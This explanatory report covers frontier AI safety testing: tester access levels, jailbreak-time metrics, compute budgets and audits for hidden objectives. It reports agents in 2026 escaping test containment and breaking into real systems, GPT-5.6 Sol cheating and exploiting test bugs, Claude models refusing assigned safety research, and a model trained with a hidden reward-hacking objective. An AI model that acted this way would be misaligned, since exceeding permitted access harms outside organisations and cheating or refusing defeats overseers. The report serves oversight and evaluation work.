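1. the ordinary programming interface with its usual filters
2. the same interface with the filters off
3. a helpful-only or base model
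4. fine-tuning without safety restrictions
5. direct access to activations or weights.

A base model has not yet been trained to refuse requests. The survey appeared again in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model (GPT-5) | Helpful-only or base model, plus chain of thought for evaluators who needed it (GPT-5.5) |
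| Google DeepMind | Filters off (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Filters off (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | No information | Helpful-only or base model |
| xAI | Helpful-only or base model (Grok-4) | No survey response |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model (GLM-4.6) | No outside testing |
| Anthropic | Level not given (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Level not given (Claude Opus 4.7) |

No developer in the table reported going beyond the third level in either edition. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in the summer of 2025 that it had already given outsiders a helpful-only model for o3. Z.ai changed the most. It reported giving its outside tester, a research academy under China's industry ministry, a helpful-only or base model in 2025, and it reported no commissioned outside testing in 2026.

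The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies that sign it must give independent evaluators adequate access to models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. The code's examples of adequate access include access to activations, gradients (which show how small changes to the model would affect its output), chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories should also supply information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results.

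None of the answers mentions activations or gradients. Access may still be adequate, since the code offers these as examples and many tests don't need them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that red teaming can assess deployment risks with access to models and systems at the usual stages, but that deeper access might help with measuring capabilities thoroughly and with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their argument is persuasive for jailbreaks, but less so for testing whether a model is hiding something, because its outputs may be the least reliable evidence testers have.

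The answers are also hard to compare. A company reports the highest level of access any tester had, so one organisation may have received a helpful-only model while all the others used the ordinary interface. Google DeepMind removed only the mitigations relevant to each tester's field. xAI didn't name its testers in 2025, so outsiders can't ask them what they received. Anthropic's answer is missing, but its work with the two government institutes included unprotected and helpful-only versions. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run almost any of these tests themselves, but only after release.

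A developer may also be able to see what testers ask, and a testing organisation's private questions lose much of their value if the developer can train on them. Google DeepMind told the institute that it doesn't log outside testers' inputs and outputs before release, though some testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers to delete this data on request where technically possible, which it isn't for every new model. The EU code bars signatories from storing or analysing test data without the evaluators' permission if this would undermine the integrity of the evaluation.

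### Reviewing a test instead of repeating it

In 2025 OpenAI gave outsiders access to its evidence instead of asking them to run the tests. It was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that users could train to stop refusing requests without facing a filter or account ban. OpenAI therefore had to estimate how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this itself. The company used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model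 has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that, even after this training, the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field.

Few organisations outside the largest AI companies have the equipment and skill to run such an experiment. OpenAI argued that an independent attempt would probably not have revealed the worst case. A weak attempt that failed to make the model dangerous might even have been misleading, because a better-equipped group might still have succeeded. OpenAI instead asked METR and other reviewers to look for flaws in its methods.

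According to METR (2025), the reviewers first received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. They then met OpenAI's researchers to clarify the details. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve either the tests or the methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain.

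METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in biology protocols. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations, so a model's ProtocolQA score could strongly affect whether OpenAI classed it as "High". At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training data with deliberate errors in protocols, so that a low score would be less likely to result from a lack of practice. It also fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test, then reran all the models.

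OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's breakdown by category adds up to eight. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for the "High" classification, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it made the judgement through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

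The most important gap in the review is that METR could not check whether the results were below OpenAI's threshold, because it didn't know what the threshold was. The review also did not cover whether the threshold was sensible. METR could judge whether OpenAI had made a serious attempt to bring out the model's capabilities, and the changes show that its advice improved that attempt.

METR did not fine-tune gpt-oss itself during the review, so it couldn't confirm that another team with the same resources would get the same result. It also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The threat model left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively for its own work and release the new weights, which others could then develop further.

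METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and sent its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and the confidential draft. Readers therefore lost some evidence about OpenAI's response on the thresholds, the point METR found least satisfactory. Anthropic was more open when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and let METR read the full text and comment on the redactions in the public version.

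### When the tested model gets access too

Like testers, agents get access during a test. This may include software tools, a simulated company network and sometimes an internet connection. In 2026, several agents used that access, or access they weren't supposed to have, to reach real systems.

| Test | Planned internet access | What went wrong | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking exercises | None | An agent got out of an isolated environment | It reached Hugging Face's live systems |
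| Anthropic models in third-party environments | None | A configuration error left the internet available | Models broke into three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | None | A configuration error left the internet available | A model broke into a real website |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at UK AISI | Yes, on purpose | The agents had no explicit rules for using it | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm |

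In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that one exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, leaving out those safeguards, which makes a capability test informative, also made this one more dangerous.

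OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The three incidents took place in six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

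In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise and had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but even one run can end in a break-in. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted from Anthropic's report that the earliest incident dated from April. The company found it only in July. It had kept the transcripts, but apparently nobody had searched them for this kind of failure.

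The Irregular case was similar. OpenAI (2026) explains that the firm had told the models they had no internet access when they did. The fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and broke in through a basic weakness. Irregular has also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. A mistake by a firm that works for several developers can therefore affect all of them.

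A model that mistakes a real company for a fictional one hasn't knowingly attacked anyone, so the misconfigured tests are stronger evidence of poor containment than of the models' willingness to do harm. They also reveal a weakness in the common practice of telling a model that nothing in the exercise is real, because the model has less reason to hold back if that statement is wrong.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

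UK AISI gave its agents a live internet connection so they could find and download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the cyber classifiers turned off to measure what the models could do. The agents had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a piece of hidden text. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

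UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person there rejected it. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved real outside accounts and services that it didn't need to complete the exercise.

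According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. All the attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but by then agents had been acting outside their permitted scope for about three days. OpenAI says it heard from the institute on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

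The 8% rate doesn't apply to the released products, since neither model is commercially available in the configuration that UK AISI tested. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute urged "caution and nuance" in interpreting the results. The rate also can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500. All of UK AISI's agents had internet access by design and a hard task that gave them a reason to use it, whereas Anthropic's figure includes every run in which a model might have found a connection.

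The danger of giting testers access to a model comes from combining permissions. Turning off the classifiers lets testers see what the model can do, and a live internet connection lets them see how it would act with real tools. When testers have both, little stops an agent that misunderstands its limits from reaching a stranger's computer. Written rules about internet use would probably have helped in UK AISI's test, but they are a poor substitute for a barrier because an agent can break them.

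### How the test set-ups changed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It improved the isolation of its training systems, tightened network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. A large reinforcement-learning run stayed paused until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place, and a few smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

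For outside tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it and its partners:

- identify evaluations that carry a higher risk
- agree on what is in scope
- decide on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards
- isolate the test, handle passwords and other credentials, and monitor the agents
- decide when to stop
- report incidents to one another.

The incidents suggest why each item is on the list. UK AISI's agents had no clear rule about what was in scope on the open internet, and Irregular's supposedly isolated environment had an unintended connection. The list was a plan when OpenAI published it on 4 August, so it doesn't by itself show that testing became safer.

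Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to its environment and began writing a paper on how to contain cyber tests. Anthropic suspended some external cyber evaluations, notified the organisations that its models had broken into, and tightened containment and monitoring. On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

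Cutting every test off from the internet would be simpler, but an agent that can't download tools may fail at an attack it could manage in the real world. The developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Testers could instead allow connections only to a short list of sites, or supply copies of common tools inside the closed environment. They could also turn off the classifiers that block harmful requests but keep a separate monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the permitted networks. These measures take more preparation than an open connection, and none would have been enough in the Hugging Face case if the barrier had the same flaw.

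The incidents may also have affected how much access developers are willing to give. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected US organisations because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. But it had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let the institute test it. Ticong found no explanation for the difference, so a link with the July incident is only a guess.

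Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows. With only public access, UK AISI could attack Fable's safeguards after release, but it would have much more difficulty finding out what the model can do without them, and the best time to influence the safeguards would have passed. Anthropic gives UK AISI access to its models voluntarily, so the detailed access UK AISI had in 2025 did not guarantee any access to the next model.

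## Setting the time and compute budget

UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. Even testers with excellent access can't do much in three days, so planners also have to decide how long testing should last and how much compute it can use. Developers report time and compute in several units that are easy to confuse.

### Days, hours, attempts and tokens

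A testing budget has four parts:

- the calendar days during which testers can use the model
- the hours that experts spend on the work
- the number of attempts an attacker makes at each goal
- the computing power that the tested model or an automated attacker uses, often counted in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

The number of days allowed for testing is a poor guide to how many hours people work or how much computing they use. OpenAI's 19 biology testers had ten days with GPT-5, which would have meant about 1,500 hours of work if everyone had worked full time. They worked about 380 hours, an average of two hours per person per day. The 700,000 chip-hours that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5.6 jailbreak search measure computing, not the time people spent on the attacks.

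How testers divide a budget also matters. Ten people working for one day use as many hours as one person working for ten days, but the group is more likely to try different ideas, while the person working alone can learn from each failure. Testers can similarly split a model's tokens among several short attempts or use them all on one long attempt that leaves room to correct mistakes.

Testers can sometimes use less compute if they spend more time improving the model's set-up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two weeks of work on the instructions and tools that the institute gives a model for cyber tasks. With the improved set-up, the model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens that the old set-up needed.

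### Disclosed testing periods

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. The last column shows where each figure first appeared.

| Model and release | Testers | Disclosed period | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | External experts | Recruitment began in August 2022; length of access not given | System card |
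| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | Technical report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red teamers | Early March to late June, including about ten weeks before launch | System card |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
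| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before release | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | System card |
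| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April | System card |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms the dates in the last row. The other rows are somewhat less certain because miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries.

Testers who get access a week before a release may have less than a week to work. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but Stein and colleagues, in a paper cited by miclchen, write that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate the model. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15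 working days.

The table is weak evidence that testing has shrunk from months to days. GPT-4o's red teamers looked for many kinds of harm over several stages of training, while METR measured particular capabilities. Many developers also did not disclose how long their outside testing lasted. The fairest comparison is between UK AISI's three tests of Claude models, which lasted less than a week, eight days and three working days. All three were short, and Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

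Short testing periods can leave important work undone. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and a second on 26 January. Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. That was better than publishing a weak one, but Anthropic released the model without an assessment from Apollo.

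SecureBio finished an assessment of GPT-5.5 in the eight days it had, but it didn't systematically test whether jailbreaks could get past the safeguards, so it remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could do so. The two checkpoints it tested also differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat the tests on the final version. OpenAI doesn't say whether a lack of time caused either gap.

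Published figures for some newer models can't be added to the table because they use different units. Anthropic reported the hours its outside cyber testers worked on Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI reported the number of attempts per scenario in Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra.

### Time to the first universal jailbreak

UK AISI measures how strong a system's safeguards are by recording how long its expert testers take to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than recording only whether they succeed, because by December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested.

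The table combines figures from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* with figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk Xander Davies of UK AISI gave that month (Davies, 2025).

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
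| The same model, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the best-known result, a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes it as an improvement "between model generations". AISI says only that the two were leading systems released between 2024 and 2025, so they may not come from the same company, as the press release's wording could suggest. Providers differ by a factor of ten even among recent models, so some of the increase could come from comparing two companies.

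The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of request. Companies have added separate monitoring models for biological misuse, and these may not stop other harmful requests. Open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, are much easier to attack. A more capable model doesn't necessarily take longer to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in safeguards.

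UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5. It drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified, but that doesn't show how long UK AISI would have needed to find a new one.

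Six hours for cyber misuse is longer than the ten minutes that Davies reported for harmful requests outside biology. But the difference doesn't measure OpenAI's progress, because his figure covers other kinds of request and comes from another model.

### Whose hours count

Davies describes time to attack as a "pretty rough metric". One weakness is that it depends on what the testers already know. In the ten-minute case, UK AISI's team used a public attack it already knew about, and the ten minutes didn't include the time other people had spent inventing it. The seven-hour case required a new attack, but the testers had long experience with earlier systems. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

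The same team's results are also hard to compare over time. If testers improve while a safeguard stays the same, the safeguard will appear to get weaker. If both improve equally, the time needed to break the safeguard may not change, even though an ordinary attacker now faces a much harder task. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool can replace hours of expert work with computing, so recording only the hours would understate the resources an attack required.

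Luck also affects whether a test finds a jailbreak. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding one in every hour of work, and needs seven hours on average. The chance that it finds nothing in t hours is then e^(−t/7), which is about 75% for a two-hour test and 6% for a 20-hour test. A two-hour test will therefore usually give a reassuring result, even for a system that the same team could break within a day.

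Under the same assumption, if two systems were equally strong, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one comparison in 43. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is therefore unlikely to be luck alone. An increase from six hours to seven is almost no evidence that the second system is stronger, because equally strong systems would show at least that proportional increase in 46% of comparisons. Real testers learn as they work and start with known attacks, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a single measurement can show.

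The measure also doesn't capture how dangerous the answers are. For the 40-fold comparison, UK AISI counted an attack as successful when the model complied with a high share of requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

### How low compute budgets hide capability

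A capability test can also end too early because the model runs out of tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warned that common limits may make models look less capable of cyberattacks than they are. AISI and the security firm Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also gave the models a way to condense the record of their earlier work.

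The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful attempt until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate followed roughly this pattern, where B is the number of tokens allowed:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B).

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but it shows why testing hard tasks thoroughly takes so much compute.

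AISI's mid-2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. For cyber tasks, it estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take.

| Test | Effect of a larger token budget |
|---|---|
| Best models' cyber time horizon | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens; about 14 hours with 50 million |
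| One recent model's cyber time horizon | About 40 minutes with 2.5 million; about 4 hours with 50 million |
| A simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours | No model finished with less than 30 million |
| Software engineering | Performance up about 25% from 1 million to 10 million |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Performance up about 22%, with a maximum of 5 million |
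| HealthBench | No further gain beyond the usual budget |

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The limit also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

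OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 suggest extra computing can improve performance in biology too. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computing in parallel. On a test of the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% (leaving out refusals), while Pro scored just above, at 81.67%. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, and Pro scored almost seven points higher than GPT-5.5. A tester who tested only the ordinary setting would have missed most of that gain.

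More compute doesn't always help. AISI thinks it helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and less when feedback is weak, as in HealthBench's medical conversations. The March post also notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit from very large budgets. But a score that stops rising can be misleading. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the cause may be a time limit or a cap on turns, which prevents the model from using additional tokens.

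AISI's cyber results have limits as well. In the March experiment, it couldn't separate precisely how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the tools around them. The samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets helped, but too small to estimate the success rate at any one budget precisely. The case for larger budgets in cyber tests still seems strong, because a real attacker could easily afford them. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

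### Choosing and reporting a compute budget

AISI recommends testing models at several budgets and publishing a curve of the scores instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that a model had stopped solving new tasks. In the March post, it asked evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that was given too small a budget.

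UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 shows why evaluators should report compute limits alongside scores. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving with more tokens at both limits. In one simulation, the model completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a five-attempt test would have missed this ability 59% of the time. Planners should therefore budget enough compute for repeated attempts as well as long ones.

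To help choose a budget, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as a larger budget makes successes more common, and rises again when the model wastes tokens on attempts it has already ruined. AISI suggests setting the budget where cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending.

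This is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate the worst case. Suppose that 100 attempts at $10 each produce 30 successes, and 100 attempts at $40 each produce 40. The smaller budget costs about $33 per success and the larger one $100, but the larger one produces more successes, and a well-funded group might willingly pay for them. A test of severe risk should probably go beyond the budget with the lowest cost per success.

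### What limits testing in practice

Token prices are unlikely to be the main obstacle to the cyber tests AISI describes. Its mid-2026 analysis included 78 narrow cyber tasks. Running each one ten times at $10 per attempt would cost about $7,800 per model, which is little for a frontier developer. Much longer tasks would cost more. In one test by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software.

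Launch dates are harder to work around. In OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test of GPT-5.5, people supervised and redirected research campaigns that lasted several days. An outside team with eight days could run many such campaigns in parallel but only a few in sequence, so it would have little chance to learn from one before planning the next. If testers find a jailbreak near the end, the developer also needs time to fix it, and the testers need time to attack the fix.

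Staff can be scarce even when there is enough compute. Someone has to read the results and determine whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because the test software broke. For example, GPT-5.5's frequent refusals limited what SecureBio could conclude from one biology test. AISI has released a tool that saves some effort by stopping a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough and continuing where the result is still uncertain, but people still have to interpret the result.

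### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it accept specific commitments on testing resources. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall within its scope. Its requirements for full risk assessments apply to internal teams and to independent external evaluators:

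- enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults, run them and analyse the results, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods
- enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- enough staff, with both technical expertise and knowledge of the risk
- enough engineering support to find software faults or refusals that make a model look less capable.

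Companies must also try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The Code lists varying the model's compute budget as one way to do this. A developer that tested cyber risk with 2.5 million tokens, when attackers could easily pay for 50 million, would struggle to meet that requirement.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period, so it doesn't forbid a shorter one. The 20 days also cover designing tests and analyzing the results, and evaluators can do some of that work without the model. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 therefore don't by themselves show a breach. Even so, most of the evaluators' periods in the table of disclosed cases are well short of four weeks. METR's access to GPT-5 came closest. If it lasted from the first checkpoint until the release, METR had 20 business days.

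Under the Code, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so some models need less of it. Developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and simpler automated tests during development don't have to meet the requirements on time and staff.

### A fixed minimum or a budget scaled to risk

A fixed minimum testing period prevents a developer from shortening the tests to meet a launch date. If a developer has promised 20 business days, it can't cut the testing to three because a competitor has announced a release. Evaluators can also plan their staffing, and nobody has to predict how dangerous a model is before testing it. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that miclchen quotes, says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems.

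But applying the minimum to every release would take a lot of time and staff. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a four-week test would have taken up almost 40% of the time between them. Outside evaluators who work with several developers would quickly run short of staff, perhaps because they were testing minor updates. A minimum number of days also doesn't guarantee that testers work on most of those days or that the model gets enough tokens.

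By scaling the budget to risk, developers can put effort where it is most likely to matter. Testers who can break a safeguard in ten minutes don't need four weeks to show that it is weak, but they may need many hours to learn anything about a strong one. Anthropic scaled its testing to risk when it ran only automated biology tests on Sonnet 5 because the model didn't advance the frontier.

A developer has to estimate a model's risk before setting the budget, often from quick tests that use little compute. AISI's results suggest that such tests underestimate new models the most, because newer models gain more from extra compute. A developer could therefore run a small test, conclude that the model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, and use that to justify another small test.

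This makes a minimum period worthwhile for any model that might have significant new abilities, with more hours and tokens wherever the results are still changing. Minor updates could get less time and compute, as long as the evidence that they are minor includes at least one test with a large compute budget. The Code comes fairly close to this, but it lets the developer, which has a launch date to meet, judge whether a shorter period is appropriate.

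## Looking for failures nobody has predicted

Four weeks of testing with a large token budget can measure a known failure precisely and still miss one that no test covers. Developers and institutes therefore also use methods that don't require a complete list of possible failures. They let testers explore freely, have AI models act out invented situations, and replay old conversations with a new model. They also plant flaws in models to measure how well their auditors find them. All these methods still depend on someone deciding where to look or what counts as a problem.

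### Open-ended exploration

This kind of testing revealed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated its users' voices. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of testing by more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI asked them to explore the model's abilities and look for new risks as well as attack its safeguards, so they had reason to report a strange voice even when the words were harmless.

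The testers also needed to hear the model, because transcripts of the same conversations would not have revealed the failure. They spoke with it through an internal tool at first and through the iPhone app in the last phase. Their early access also gave OpenAI time to respond before it released the voice feature. The company restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier that detects when the output departs from them.

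Exploration works better with many testers, because one person is unlikely to encounter a rare failure. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who holds 200 conversations has about an 18% chance of encountering it. A hundred such testers would almost certainly encounter it several times between them. A tester still has to recognise it as a fault and report it, so the instructions matter here too.

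A narrow test can also reveal something unexpected if people read what the model did as well as its score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research, citing concerns about its direction or scope, or about taking part in their own training. A score that counted only sabotage would have missed these refusals, which are a problem for a company that relies on the models for safety work.

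Outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, but Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies so often that METR did not consider the measurement robust. In UK AISI's cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

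OpenAI published these findings on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Its own tests had also found that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. Exploration had therefore revealed a tendency to ignore a task's limits, but someone still had to imagine how serious that behaviour could become. None of the card's alignment tests examined whether an agent stuck on a hard problem would attack a stranger's systems.

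### Planting flaws to test the auditors

Free exploration doesn't show how much the explorers missed. An auditing game can give some idea. One team plants a flaw in a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can count how often the searchers find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had only been taught about, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for the user.

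Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API and did not identify it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Deeper access probably explains much of the difference, but only one team had restricted access, so the teams' skills could also have mattered.

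Three successes out of four suggest a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also searched for the same flaw, so the result is some evidence of how often a team would find that flaw, but very little evidence of what share of different flaws one team would find. Estimating that share would require testing teams on many models with different flaws.

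Software engineers have long used a similar idea, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose that testers plant s flaws and find k of them, and along the way they also find r real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, then

estimated number of real flaws = r × s / k.

If searchers find eight of ten planted flaws and four real ones, the estimate is five real flaws in total, with one still hidden. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, the searchers have found 40% of them, and the true total is about ten, with six still hidden.

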